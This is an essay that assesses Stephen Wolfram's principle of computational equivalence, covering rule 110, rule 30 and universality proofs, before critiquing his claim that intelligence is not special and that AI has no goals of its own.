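# Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence and the claim that intelligence is not special

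## What the principle says and how well it is supported

The principle of computational equivalence is the conjecture that, roughly, a brain, a computer and a fast-flowing stream all compute at the same level of sophistication, and that no higher level exists. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of the software system Mathematica, proposed it in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a study of very simple programs and the complicated pictures they produce. He concludes that in computation, or intelligence, humans are "no more sophisticated than all sorts of simple programs".

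Readers disagreed about the principle. Scott Aaronson, in a 2002 *Book Review* for quantum computing researchers, thought it "an expression of the conventional wisdom in theoretical computer science". Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, argued that it is "void of content". The columnist Michael Swaine had hoped to work it out for the readers of Dr. Dobb's Journal, but a month later, in *Wolfram's Computational Equivalence* (2002), he admitted that he had failed. Hector Zenil later edited a volume of scholarly essays on the principle, which includes *Computational Equivalence and Classical Recursion Theory* (2013) by the computer scientist Klaus Sutner. The principle is hard to assess partly because Wolfram's one sentence contains at least four claims, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others.

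### Cellular automata and universality

Wolfram counts any process that follows definite rules as a computation. The process does not have to handle symbols or be designed for a purpose. Natural processes count because they follow the laws of physics.

His main examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that all update together, step after step, by one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automata, the cells form a single row and each is black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule is a list of eight answers, one for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram names a rule by reading its answers as a binary number:

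| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answers 01101110 come to 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110.

When rule 30 starts with one black cell in an endless white row, the white cell just left of it has the neighbourhood 001 and turns black. The black cell, at 010, stays black, and the white cell on the right, at 100, turns black too. The second row is therefore 111. Applying the table again gives 11001, and then 1101111. The left side of the growing triangle settles into stripes, but the right side never seems to, and the column down the middle passes the standard tests of randomness, according to an amateur project's page, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*. Wolfram stresses that nobody put this complexity in, since the rule is tiny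 and the starting row could hardly be simpler.

A universal system is one that can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting state. The rule stays fixed and the starting state does the job of a program. Joosten (2012), in *On the necessity of complexity*, puts the definition in symbols. A process $\Pi$ is universal if, for every other computational process $\Theta$, there is an easy encoding $C$ such that

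$$C^{-1}(\Pi(C(x))) = \Theta(x).$$

We can get the answer that $\Theta$ would give for an input $x$ by translating $x$ into a state of $\Pi$, running $\Pi$, and translating the result back. Wolfram gives a worked example, an automaton with 19 colours that can emulate all 256 elementary rules. It represents each black or white cell of the emulated rule by a particular block of 20 cells, and takes 53 steps to reproduce one step of that rule.

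The definition requires the encoding to be "easy" because an encoder that could solve the problem itself could write the solution into the starting row, and a rule that never changes anything would then count as a universal computer. Wolfram rules this out by requiring that the encoding not be universal itself, for example by allowing it only a bounded number of steps.

### Four claims in one sentence

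Wolfram's most general statement of the principle is that "almost all processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations ...". Sophistication is his term for the level of computation a process reaches, and he holds that there is "essentially just one highest level", universality. The book's introduction gives a stronger version, which omits "almost all" and applies "whenever one sees behavior that is not obviously simple". He also describes the principle as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, so different parts of it need different kinds of support.

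The law of nature is that no real process can compute more than a universal system can. Stronger devices are conceivable, such as one with a built-in infinite table of answers that no computer could work out, but Wolfram claims that nobody could build one in our universe. This is close to the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept. The thesis says that a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer, a head that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape) can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Joosten notes that the principle implies the thesis. Wolfram's claim would be false if, for instance, physical processes used continuous quantities in a way that let them compute more than a universal system. Wolfram does not believe they do, and expects a fundamental theory of physics to settle the matter.

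Wolfram also asserts what he calls an abstract fact, that among all possible systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple, "an overwhelming fraction are universal". Examples of universal rules cannot establish this, because such rules might still be rare. Nor can anyone count the universal rules, since no general procedure decides whether a system is universal. A search would leave some rules proved universal, some proved not universal and a great many undecided, and Wolfram asserts that nearly all of the undecided ones are universal. He acknowledges in the notes that he knows no way to estimate the density of universal systems, and cannot even prove that it does not fall as rules get more complicated.

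Even if Wolfram is right about the space of all rules, nature might draw its rules from the exceptions. Engineers do this when they choose mechanisms whose behaviour they can predict, and Wolfram thinks natural selection does something similar. Where nothing forces simplicity, he guesses that nature selects its rules "in no special way", apart from a tendency towards short ones. Joosten wants a reason rather than a guess, and proposes that a process able to simulate its neighbours will tend to absorb and outlast them. Selection would then favour universality, whereas Wolfram thinks it works against it. Joosten offers the idea only as a heuristic, and it is hard to see why being able to simulate something should help a process outlast it.

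The remaining claim is about single runs of a rule. A rule is universal if, for any computation, some starting state makes the rule perform it. Even so, the starting states that actually occur could all lead to trivial computations. Wolfram acknowledges this, and adds that in the proof for rule 110 even simple computations needed "extremely complicated initial conditions". He still asserts that when a simple starting state leads to behaviour that is not obviously simple, that behaviour is almost always a computation of the top level.

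### What has a proof and what does not

The best evidence for the principle concerns rule 110. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that the rule is universal. Cook found a proof while working as Wolfram's assistant on the book, and presented it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Rule 110 covers the row with a regular background of small triangles, and localised patterns called gliders travel across it. When gliders collide, they can vanish or turn into other gliders. Cook arranged collisions to carry out the steps of a cyclic tag system, a very simple kind of computer. It has a string of 0s and 1s and a list of words that it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first digit of the string, and if that digit was a 1, it adds the current word at the end. With the words 11 and 0, the string 1 becomes 11, then 10, then 011, then 11. Cyclic tag systems can emulate any Turing machine,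 so rule 110 can as well. *Computation and Universality* (2013) ranks this as the most important result in the theory of cellular automata in twenty years.

It is surprising that a rule specified by only eight bits is enough for universal computation. Aaronson pointed out that the proof relied on an exponentially slow simulation of Turing machines by tag systems, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found an efficient method in 2006. The proof still needs an infinite starting row, with fixed patterns that repeat forever on both sides of the program. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out that the result holds for infinitely many cells, and that nothing in a cellular automaton itself determines how its rows encode inputs and outputs.

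The same issue caused a quarrel in 2007. Cook's theorem had already yielded a universal Turing machine with two states and five symbols, and Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a smaller one, with two states and three symbols, is universal. Alex Smith, a 20-year-old undergraduate in Birmingham, sent in a forty-page submission 47 days after the announcement. Wolfram recounts in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that this first version "still in effect required a separate universal computer". Smith later won the prize, and Stephen Wolfram, LLC's *Wolfram's 2,3 Turing machine is universal!* presents the result as "new evidence" for the principle.

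A Turing machine normally starts with a finite input on an otherwise blank tape, but Smith's starts on a tape filled with an endless pattern that never repeats. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that by this standard a much weaker kind of machine, the linear bounded automaton, would also count as universal, though it provably is not. Smith replied that someone would have to restart the weaker machine repeatedly, while the small Turing machine runs unaided. A procedure that is not universal generates the pattern on the tape, so Smith's proof meets Wolfram's condition on encodings. Someone who does not allow such a starting tape could still reject the proof. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) argues more generally that the work of translating between a physical system and the computation is "inseparable from any claim of universality". The paper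 also describes a cellular automaton that is universal but cannot support any non-trivial self-replicating pattern. So two universal systems can differ in their abilities, at least if those include something other than computing under a translation.

Most later results build on rule 110. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) applies three rules in rotation, each left-right symmetric and simpler to describe than rule 110. If the block 100 stands for 0 and the block 000 for 1, three steps of this sequence reproduce one step of rule 110 exactly. Among single elementary rules, rule 110 is universal, and so are the three rules obtained from it by swapping left with right, black with white, or both. In 2018, *Rule Primality, Minimal Generating Sets, Turing-Universality and Causal Decomposition* still listed the universality of any other elementary rule as an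 open question.

Rule 30 is the important missing case. In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), Wolfram divided one-dimensional automata into four classes by their behaviour and suggested universality only for the fourth, where localised structures move and interact. Rule 110 is in that class, but rule 30 is in the third, where behaviour looks random throughout. The 2002 principle extends universality to such rules too, and without them its "almost all" would lose much of its meaning.

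Nobody had proved rule 30 universal by December 2026. Cook's method does not carry over. Wolfram searched many billions of cases without finding a useful set of localised structures in rule 30, and the structures he did find all move at the same speed, so they never meet. He calls rule 30's universality a "very strong belief". *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021) tried representing each cell of another rule by a fixed block of rule 30's cells. With blocks of 2 to 11 cells, neither rule 30 nor rule 45 can emulate anything with more than one state. Rule 54, by comparison, emulates seven other elementary rules.

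This is some evidence against Wolfram's belief, though I would not call it strong if one takes his account of encodings seriously. He had already remarked that if many simple rules are universal, simple encodings cannot connect them all. But a universality visible only through a very complicated encoding is also very hard to look for. Mathematicians are still working on far more basic questions about rule 30. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (September 2026) rules out a cell that keeps one colour for ever when the starting pattern is finite, but leaves open whether a cell's colours can repeat in a longer cycle. A month later, *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) classified elementary rules under a different, finite notion of universality, and the general question about rule 30 is the main open problem there too.

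### One run of a universal system

Most of Wolfram's support for the claim about single runs consists of pictures, but he does have one argument. When rule 30 starts from a single black cell, all 1,024 possible blocks of ten black or white cells have appeared by step 113. As far as Wolfram can tell, every block of any length eventually appears. The pattern might then serve as "a kind of directory of all possible computations", because each block is the beginning of some run.

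This does not establish the claim, for several reasons. The appearance of every block has been observed only for short blocks and has not been proved. A directory of rule 30's runs contains all computations only if rule 30 is universal, which is in doubt. A block also controls its own future only briefly, because the influence of the surrounding cells moves inward by one cell from each side at every step. A finite block therefore determines only a finite triangle of later cells. Finding the right entry in the directory may also take all the effort that the computation was supposed to save. Finally, a program that counts upwards in binary will also eventually write out every block, and few people would consider counting equivalent to everything a computer can do.

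Wolfram grants that specific computations may be "quite impractical to find", but he takes the principle to include the further claim that essentially any complex behaviour one sees is itself a computation of equivalent sophistication. Universality, as defined above, is a property of a system that accepts many different inputs, so a single run from a fixed start cannot have it. Wolfram seems aware of this gap, since he describes this part of the principle as a new way to define computation, under which each piece of complex behaviour is a "lump of computation", much as physicists treat all sorts of microscopic motion as heat. Such a definition may be useful, but it cannot be evidence that the lumps are equally sophisticated.

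Foundalis tested the claim on rule 110, using random starting rows of 100, 200 and 300 cells with white cells on either side. In all 236 trials, the gliders collided for a while and then separated onto parallel or diverging paths, after which the rest of the run was predictable. For the most common type of pattern, the unpredictable phase averaged about 1,500 steps for the shortest rows and about 2,800 for the longest.

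Foundalis's conclusion is too strong, and part of the reasoning is wrong. Foundalis says that finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory, can handle every computation that is sure to end. But they cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances, a task that always ends. A computation that ends may also be a perfectly valid one. And Cook's programs need an infinite patterned row, so short rows on a white background were unlikely to contain one. The trials still give the sceptic some support, since a sceptic would predict that a rule capable of any computation mostly settles down when given ordinary starts.

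### Levels between simple and universal

A different objection comes from mathematical logic. A problem is undecidable if no program answers every case of it correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, and every universal system has an undecidable halting problem. In 1944 Emil Post asked, in effect, whether some undecidable problems of this general type are strictly easier than the halting problem, meaning that even having all their answers would not let you solve it. If so, there are levels between the computable and the universal, and "just one highest level" is an incomplete description.

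Such levels exist. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik each proved this in the 1950s by building two sets of numbers, A and B, step by step. They go through a list of all possible programs and make sure that each one gets some question about A wrong even with access to B, and some question about B wrong even with access to A. Adding a number to make one program fail can undo the work done against another, so the programs are ranked by priority, and the work against each one needs repair only finitely often. As a result, neither set can be used to decide the other. Both are therefore undecidable, and neither is as hard as the halting problem, because a solution to the halting problem would decide both sets. Gerald Sacks later showed that between any two levels, one above the other, there is a third.

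These levels of difficulty occur in cellular automata as well as in abstract sets. Sutner (2009), in *Computational Processes and Incompleteness*, reports a theorem that for each level, there is a one-dimensional cellular automaton for which deciding whether one given row will ever evolve into another has exactly that difficulty.

Wolfram replies that the intermediate level appears only in what one chooses to call the output, and that the Friedberg-Muchnik construction is full of internal parts that are "definitely universal". Sutner built a formal test of this idea. He defines a process as a starting row of symbols and a simple rule that rewrites the row step by step. An observer with a small fixed memory extracts information from each row. The observer must be limited because a powerful one could do its own computing, and then even a row of zeros that just gets longer would count as maximally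 complex. Sutner proved that a simplified version of the construction is not intermediate under this definition, because the observer can extract both of the sets being constructed, and the two together are as hard as the halting problem.

So the reply works for the standard case. Sutner conjectures that it works in general, but notes that the question was still open for a different construction by Antonín Kučera. Wolfram's claim also gains some support from the fact that logicians built every known intermediate problem specifically to be intermediate. Together, these facts are consistent with "almost all". They fit the introduction's wording less well, and they make the sophistication of a process depend on what an observer may read from it, which is the encoding problem again.

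Joosten specifies that "intermediate" here means undecidable but not universal. The problems that programs can solve fall into many further levels below that, and some natural problems provably need far more time than others. A process could be decidable, be hard to compute and look complicated without being universal.

### "Obviously simple"

In practice, Wolfram calls behaviour obviously simple when it is repetitive or nested, which is the sort of order that the eye or a standard analysis can detect. He gives no formal definition of the term or, as Sutner complains, of a computational process or sophistication. Wolfram admits that he knows of a few systems based on numbers whose behaviour is neither repetitive nor nested but can still be analysed fairly completely. He says that these are exceptions and that the principle allows for them.

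A defender of the principle can say of any awkward case that it was obviously simple after all, or that it is one of the few exceptions "almost all" allows. Foundalis's trials are open to the first answer, since gliders on diverging paths do look simple once they have separated. One objection is that the principle is empty, because removing everything a defender could explain away leaves only the already known fact that some automata are universal under special starting conditions. Joosten is less critical and compares the principle with the second law of thermodynamics, which also contains a vague "almost all". The comparison is too generous, because nobody has a way to measure sophistication as physicists can measure entropy.

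Wolfram says how each part could be wrong: the law of nature could conflict with observation, the abstract fact could be a mistaken deduction, and the definition could prove useless. He also expects specific applications to produce more precise statements. But on the same page he guesses that almost any statement that is easy to investigate by "the traditional methods of mathematical proof" will be "largely irrelevant to the true Principle of Computational Equivalence".

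This remark would rule out Friedberg and Muchnik's result as an objection to the principle, but it would also rule out the results of Cook and Smith, which are traditional mathematical proofs and the principle's firmest support. Wolfram cannot consistently accept theorems that favour the principle and call the others irrelevant. If somebody proved that rule 30, his leading example of complexity from a simple rule, is not universal, the remark would let him reply that the theorem was about something else.

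## From equal computation to the claim that intelligence is not special

Wolfram's route from the principle to his claim about intelligence has four steps:

1. A brain is a physical system that follows definite rules, so whatever it does is a computation.
2. Intelligence is the ability to do sophisticated computations.
3. By the principle of computational equivalence, the weather, turbulent fluids and many very simple programs do computations as sophisticated as a brain's.
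4. So nothing abstract separates human intelligence from what goes on in them. Only the details differ.

The claim about the weather depends on the principle, which is still a conjecture. Even if the principle is true, concluding that intelligence is not special also requires a link between intelligence and sophisticated computation. Wolfram has grown more confident in that link over the years.

In *Intelligence in the Universe*, a section of the last chapter of his 2002 book, Wolfram admits that the definition of intelligence has never been quite clear. He argues only that "in as much as intelligence is associated with" sophisticated computation, it should not take billions of years of evolution to produce, and we should see it all over the place. People who say that the weather has a mind of its own are in effect attributing something like intelligence to a moving fluid, and he thinks they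 have a point. Wolfram (2016) dropped the condition in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, a talk for the website Edge. He described his "realization that intelligence and computation are the same thing", and said that he had shown scientifically that no bright line divides them.

The book's phrase "associated with" could mean that intelligence needs sophisticated computation, which is plausible, or that sophisticated computation is enough for intelligence. The argument depends on the second claim.

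Wolfram argues for the claim by going through the abilities that might mark out true intelligence and finding each of them in systems that nobody would normally call intelligent. A fluid that carves a channel into a solid surface has a kind of memory, because the channel lasts and affects its later flow. A fluid moving around a complicated object adapts, in the sense that it minimises the energy it dissipates. Any computation has features that one can view as abstract representations of its input. Wolfram guesses that no general definition of intelligence is possible, and that any workable definition will depend on specific details of human intelligence.

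These examples show that each ability, if described loosely enough, can be found somewhere. They don't show that a river has all of these abilities, or enough of any one to do much with it. For example, a river cannot use the channel it carved in one valley to get through another, while a person who has learned to read one map can usually read others.

In the Edge talk Wolfram also cites his own engineering as support. He once believed that a system for answering factual questions would need something like a brain. After he came to think there was no bright line between intelligence and computation, he built WolframAlpha, which answers such questions by ordinary computation. Its success is good evidence that question answering needs less than people had assumed. But he also says in the talk that computers were hopeless at recognising objects in pictures until engineers trained large neural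 networks to do it. His own network was trained on 30 million images. So for some abilities it mattered a great deal which computation the machine was doing.

### What Wolfram thinks is left

Wolfram argues that the particulars of their biology, psychology and cultural history distinguish people and give them their purposes. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which people can upload their minds, and a trillion "souls" live in a box next to a rock. Electrons are doing elaborate things in both. The difference, Wolfram says, is that the activity in the box derives from the history of civilisation and the activity in the rock from its geological history.

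But the souls also seem to differ from the rock in that they could answer questions. If you asked one of them something, its answer would depend on what you asked. With the rock, you could only pick out some later arrangement of electrons and decide that it stands for an answer.

Wolfram regards his conclusion that intelligence is not special as the next step in a familiar series. In *Historical Perspectives*, he recalls that science first removed the Earth from its special position, then found nothing very special about the origin of our species, and then nothing special about what we are made of. He finds it "a little humbling" that people can compute no more than very simple cellular automata can, but adds that the principle also puts us on the same level as the whole universe. The earlier steps are no evidence that this one is right, and they were narrower. Copernicus, for example, showed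 that the Earth is not at the centre of things, but it is still the only planet on which anyone has found life.

Wolfram applies the same view to aliens in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), which begins with a start-up pitch he once heard for sending tiny spacecraft to find alien intelligence and bring back its technology. He imagines one of them reaching a planet covered in swirling patterns like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. The craft sends down a probe, the pattern changes slightly, the craft sends another, and soon there is a sort of conversation. The craft then returns to Earth and exchanges radio signals with something that might be a phone mast or a person with a radio set. In both cases a signal goes in, a physical process happens and a signal comes out. Wolfram concludes that "there's nothing abstractly different going on", and that anyone who calls the events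 on Earth intelligence should call the swirling patterns intelligence too.

In Wolfram's view, alien intelligence is all around us, but we don't notice it because it is so unlike us. He pictures minds as points in "rulial space", an abstract space of all possible computational rules. Human minds are close together in this space. Dogs might be close enough for the human idea of excitement to apply to them, but the weather is much further away.

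To recognise an alien or artificial intelligence, we then have to find a system whose details are similar enough to ours, as Wolfram had already argued in 2002. He compares this with recognising life. We can easily tell what is alive on Earth because all living things here share many chemical and structural details, but Wolfram thinks no reasonable general definition of life exists either. He also warns against reading too much into a signal. Nikola Tesla thought strange radio sounds came from Martians, but they came from the Earth's upper atmosphere. Even a broadcast of the prime numbers would prove little, since Wolfram once made a small cellular automaton that produces them.

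Wolfram is right that a single output is poor evidence of intelligence. But scientists did find out what had made the sounds Tesla heard, and anyone who examines Wolfram's automaton can see that it only generates primes. A mathematician who can list the primes can also explain why there is no largest one. If the spacecraft tried to teach the planet arithmetic, the planet's responses would look much less impressive.

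### Bigger brains

In his May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram argues that the equivalence of complex systems does not rule out minds much better than ours. He says there would be little to discuss if the question were about computation in general, because nearly everything above a low threshold is equally sophisticated. But brains do something more specific, which is to turn large amounts of sensory data into a small number of decisions. For many processes, the only general way to learn what they will do is to follow them step by step. Brains get by because there are always some regularities that let them jump ahead, and he suggests that a bigger brain could hold more of these in mind at once.

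By Wolfram's figures, a human brain's 100 billion neurons are enough for language that combines words into sentences, while a cat's 100 million or so seem not to be. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words. A larger brain might handle many more, follow more deeply nested sentences, control machines with more moving parts than we can manage, and see analogies between distant fields that are "in a fundamental way 'beyond us'". He compares our position to that of a dog listening to people discuss philosophy and catching only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". He applies all this to AI as well as to biological brains.

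So the essay allows large differences of degree. It also fits awkwardly with the 2002 book, in which Wolfram put the human brain, a turbulent fluid and a cellular automaton on the same level. He now describes what brains and neural networks do as "distinctly weaker" than general computation, because they have a fixed number of neurons and very little working memory (perhaps five to seven items in adults).

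The two positions are compatible if they concern different things. Wolfram says that most brain activity resembles typical processes in nature, and that conscious thought is a thin thread drawn from it. The underlying neural activity could then be computationally equivalent to the weather even if the thinking is not. But then the equivalence holds for the brain activity least like thought, which gives little support to an argument about intelligence.

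The essay also makes it harder to say that only details separate us from the weather. Having many inputs and few outputs, and using regularities to decide what to do, is a fairly abstract description that covers people, cats and language models but not storms. Wolfram thinks the core capabilities of brains and neural networks almost certainly don't depend much on the details of how they are built. He could answer that humans still choose which regularities matter. Even so, the description comes close to the general account of intelligence that he guessed in 2002 was impossible.

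### What universality leaves out

Two universal systems can compute the same things if they have unlimited time and memory and never make a mistake, but no thinking creature meets those conditions. In the Edge talk, Wolfram guesses that compiling ordinary programs for the universal Turing machine with two states and three symbols would slow them down by a factor of perhaps 10,000, maybe more. He says this hardly matters if the parts are molecules. But if a driver's half-second decision to brake were slowed by a factor of 10,000, it would take about 83 minutes.

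Cook's construction for rule 110 also tolerates errors less well than brains do. One wrong cell could send a stray glider through the pattern and ruin the result, whereas brains keep working when individual neurons die.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses a machine that looks up its replies in a giant table, which lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. The machine could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's conversation from a person's, but few people would say that it understood anything. The table would need too much memory to fit in the observable universe, so a program of realistic size has to get its replies in another way. Some philosophers have argued that it would need concepts, learning and reasoning to do so. If they are right, being compact and fast is part of what makes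 a system intelligent, and a system can be universal without being either. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a side.

Universality also describes what a system could do with a suitable starting state. A laptop with no software is as universal as one running a chess program, but it isn't playing chess. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar objection in a 2002 review of Wolfram's book. He argued that Rule 110 can run for trillions of steps and its patterns will stay at the same limited level of complexity, never turning into anything like an insect or a person.

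"Never" is too strong if taken literally. Rule 110 is universal, so if a computer can simulate an insect, rule 110 can too, given the right starting row. But whoever wrote that row would have to put in everything that makes the insect an insect, and Kurzweil was asking where that comes from. Even if Wolfram is right that complex behaviour is nearly always a computation of the highest sophistication in its own right, that doesn't answer Kurzweil's question, because a computation can be that sophisticated and still contain no insects.

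### When the translator does the work

Wolfram could reply that a storm may be doing something just as impressive as an insect, and that we merely don't know how to read it. The trouble is that with enough freedom in the reading, almost anything computes almost anything. Take a counter that adds one at each tick, and suppose we want it to find the smallest prime factor of a number:

| Number to factorise | Set the counter to | After one tick | Read the result as |
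|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 21 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 35 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 77 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Every answer is correct, but the counter did not compute any of them. To add a row for 91, someone must first work out that its smallest prime factor is 7 and write that in the last column. With a different last column, the same four ticks would give the capitals of four countries.

This trick generalizes. Suppose that a waterfall has $n$ possible starting states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and that each $s_i$ leads to its own final state $t_i$. Choose any rule $\sigma$ that rearranges the numbers from 1 to $n$, and label each $s_i$ with $i$ and each $t_i$ with $\sigma(i)$. Under these labels the waterfall computes $\sigma$, which could represent a chess program.

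Hilary Putnam gave a version of this argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and John Searle gave another in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Both were attacking the idea that the mind is a computer program. Searle granted that everything, even a waterfall, behaves as if it were intelligent under some description, but he dismissed this sense of intelligence as "of no psychological relevance at all". Wolfram's position is close to the one Searle was ridiculing, though Wolfram would exclude the counter as obviously simple.

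Aaronson thinks that the waterfall argument fails, for a reason that also bears on Wolfram's claim. To use a waterfall to play chess, you would need an efficient way to translate a chess position into a starting state of the water, and an efficient way to read a good move from the final state. Aaronson conjectures that any procedure that did this would be solving the chess problem itself, and would play equally well, with about as much computation, if the waterfall were removed. The remedy is to require that the translation procedure be too weak to solve the problem alone. Complexity theorists already do this when they define the hardest of the problems that computers can solve quickly. If they allowed the translation procedure as much computing power as the problems themselves need, every such problem would count as hardest, because the procedure could solve the original problem without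 using the system it was translating for.

This is stricter than Wolfram's condition, which is that the translator must not be universal. A program that finds prime factors by trying every possible divisor always stops and is far from universal, but it could do all the computing for the counter.

Rule 110 meets the stricter standard. Cook's translation is mechanical and, with later improvements, efficient, so rule 110 can do a laptop's work, though slowly. Nobody has a comparable translation for the weather. In the 2022 essay Wolfram cites "our inability to make computers out of, say, fluids" as a sign of how little of rulial space we have explored. A sceptic could equally take it as a sign that fluids are not doing the sort of computing Wolfram has in mind. Wolfram could relax the standard, but if the translator may do any amount of work, the counter qualifies as well, and the standard no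 longer separates simple systems from sophisticated ones.

Researchers studying animal behaviour have had a similar problem. Wolfram says in his notes on the history of the subject that unrecognised cues could often explain behaviour that had looked intelligent.

### Intelligence as success

Many researchers define intelligence by what a system achieves. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also gave it a mathematical form. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

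$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is bounded. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in many environments, and simpler environments count for more.

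*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the formula is only a theoretical definition and cannot be used directly to test real agents, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats it as one of several candidates. But the formula separates systems that Wolfram's principle groups together. If two programs run on the same laptop, and one always presses the same button while the other learns from its mistakes, they will get very different scores.

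We would have to decide what the weather's actions are and what it is trying to achieve before we could score it, and the score would depend on those choices. Legg and Hutter allow that something without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". That seems to describe the intelligence Wolfram attributes to storms.

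Recent AI shows that performance can change greatly while computational sophistication, in Wolfram's sense, stays the same. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects, each with a known, easily checked answer. In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8%. By late 2026 the best models scored several times as high when using tools.

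The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Phan and colleagues threw out questions that the models of the time could answer, which kept the early scores low, and because tools raise scores. But most of the gap is surely real, and equivalence cannot explain it, because the computers that ran the older models were already universal and no later machine can be more than that. The explanation must lie in things like the models' size, training and tools, which the principle does not cover.

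Wolfram's best reply is that such tests measure how closely a system resembles us. People wrote the exam about subjects that people study, so a mind with other concerns would fail it however much it could compute. Legg and Hutter's formula is more general, but it isn't neutral either. Somebody has to choose the programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program, and decide what counts as a reward. This supports Wolfram's guess that no definition of intelligence is entirely free of human choices.

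But choosing a test doesn't determine who passes it. Humans invented chess, but once the rules are fixed, whether a program can beat the world champion doesn't depend on our interests. Likeness to us also doesn't explain the rise in scores on the exam well. The models of early 2025 had also learned from vast amounts of human writing and were answering questions set by humans, but they got most of them wrong.

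## Why Wolfram says AI has no goals of its own

Wolfram expects machines to match human minds, but he thinks they will have no goals of their own. "An AI on its own does not have a goal," he said in the 2016 Edge talk. A version of the talk became the last chapter of *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays on AI edited by John Brockman.

In the talk Wolfram points out that we can usually explain what a thing does in two ways. A ball rolls downhill because gravity pulls it a little further at each moment. The principle of least action, a law of physics that compares whole paths and picks one out, gives the same motion, and on that description the ball seems to be trying to optimise something. The first explanation is about mechanism and the second is about purpose. His argument then goes roughly like this:

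1. We can describe any system, including a brain or a computer, by its mechanism or by a purpose.
2. Nothing in the computation itself settles which purpose is the right one, or whether there is one.
3. Purposes come from a particular history. Ours come from our biology, our psychology and our culture.
4. A machine that thinks as well as a brain has not had that history, so it lacks our goals.
5. People therefore have to supply the goals, and machines carry them out.

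Wolfram has good evidence that purposes depend on history. A thousand years ago people spent much of their time getting food and staying safe, and would have thought it crazy to walk on a treadmill for an hour. He expects purposes to change again when technology ends scarcity and (he thinks inevitably) death, because many of our present aims depend on a shortage of something, often time.

The claim that a computation does not fix its own purpose resembles the waterfall argument, but it concerns purposes rather than answers. An observer who can interpret a system in any way can find any goal in it. As with the waterfall argument, the solution may be to limit which interpretations are allowed.

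### Minimal for a purpose

Wolfram's own attempt to set such a limit came from thinking about extraterrestrials. We often recognise purpose because we recognise our own engineering. When the Antikythera mechanism, a corroded lump from an ancient shipwreck, broke open and revealed its cogs, people could tell it had been made for a purpose. That doesn't help with aliens, whose engineering might look like nothing we know. Regularity isn't much evidence of purpose either. The astronomers who first detected a pulsar's steady pulses wondered whether they had found a beacon, but the source was a spinning neutron star.

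He therefore considers a more general test, which is whether a thing is the minimal way to achieve its supposed purpose. The example in his 2002 book is a set of cellular automata that double their input, so that four black cells become eight. He found the smallest rules that do this by searching exhaustively through the possible ones. Wolfram suggests that if we found a system using one of these minimal rules, it would seem more likely that somebody had created it to double things.

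Human technology fails this test. A computer's processor, for example, is full of features that engineers inherited from earlier designs, and it is nowhere near the smallest device that could do its work. Things that nobody made can also pass the test, since Wolfram acknowledges that an exhaustive search like his could happen in nature without purpose or intelligence. He adds that we normally can't tell from a signal alone which of the many possible rules produced it.

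Someone also has to name the purpose before the test can be applied. A rule that doubles its input does many other things, and Wolfram grants that any of them could in principle be the purpose. If the purpose were to produce a rule's own exact pattern, any rule that is the shortest way to produce its pattern would pass, including many pointless ones.

Wolfram concludes that there is no abstract notion of purpose. It seems safer to conclude that minimality is a bad test of purpose, because it depends on how a thing is built rather than on what the thing does when circumstances change. William James had a better test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which is whether a thing finds another way to the same end when its path is blocked. Iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet.

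### What Wolfram leaves to people

If machines have no goals of their own, we need a way to tell them ours. Wolfram thinks ordinary English is good enough for asking a phone assistant a single question, but he ran into its limits while writing exercises for a programming book. By the end of the book, he knew exactly what code he wanted the reader to write but could describe it only in ornate English that read like a patent. He concludes that we need languages that both people and machines can read. His company's Wolfram Language is meant to be one, and he expects that most contracts will one day be written in code.

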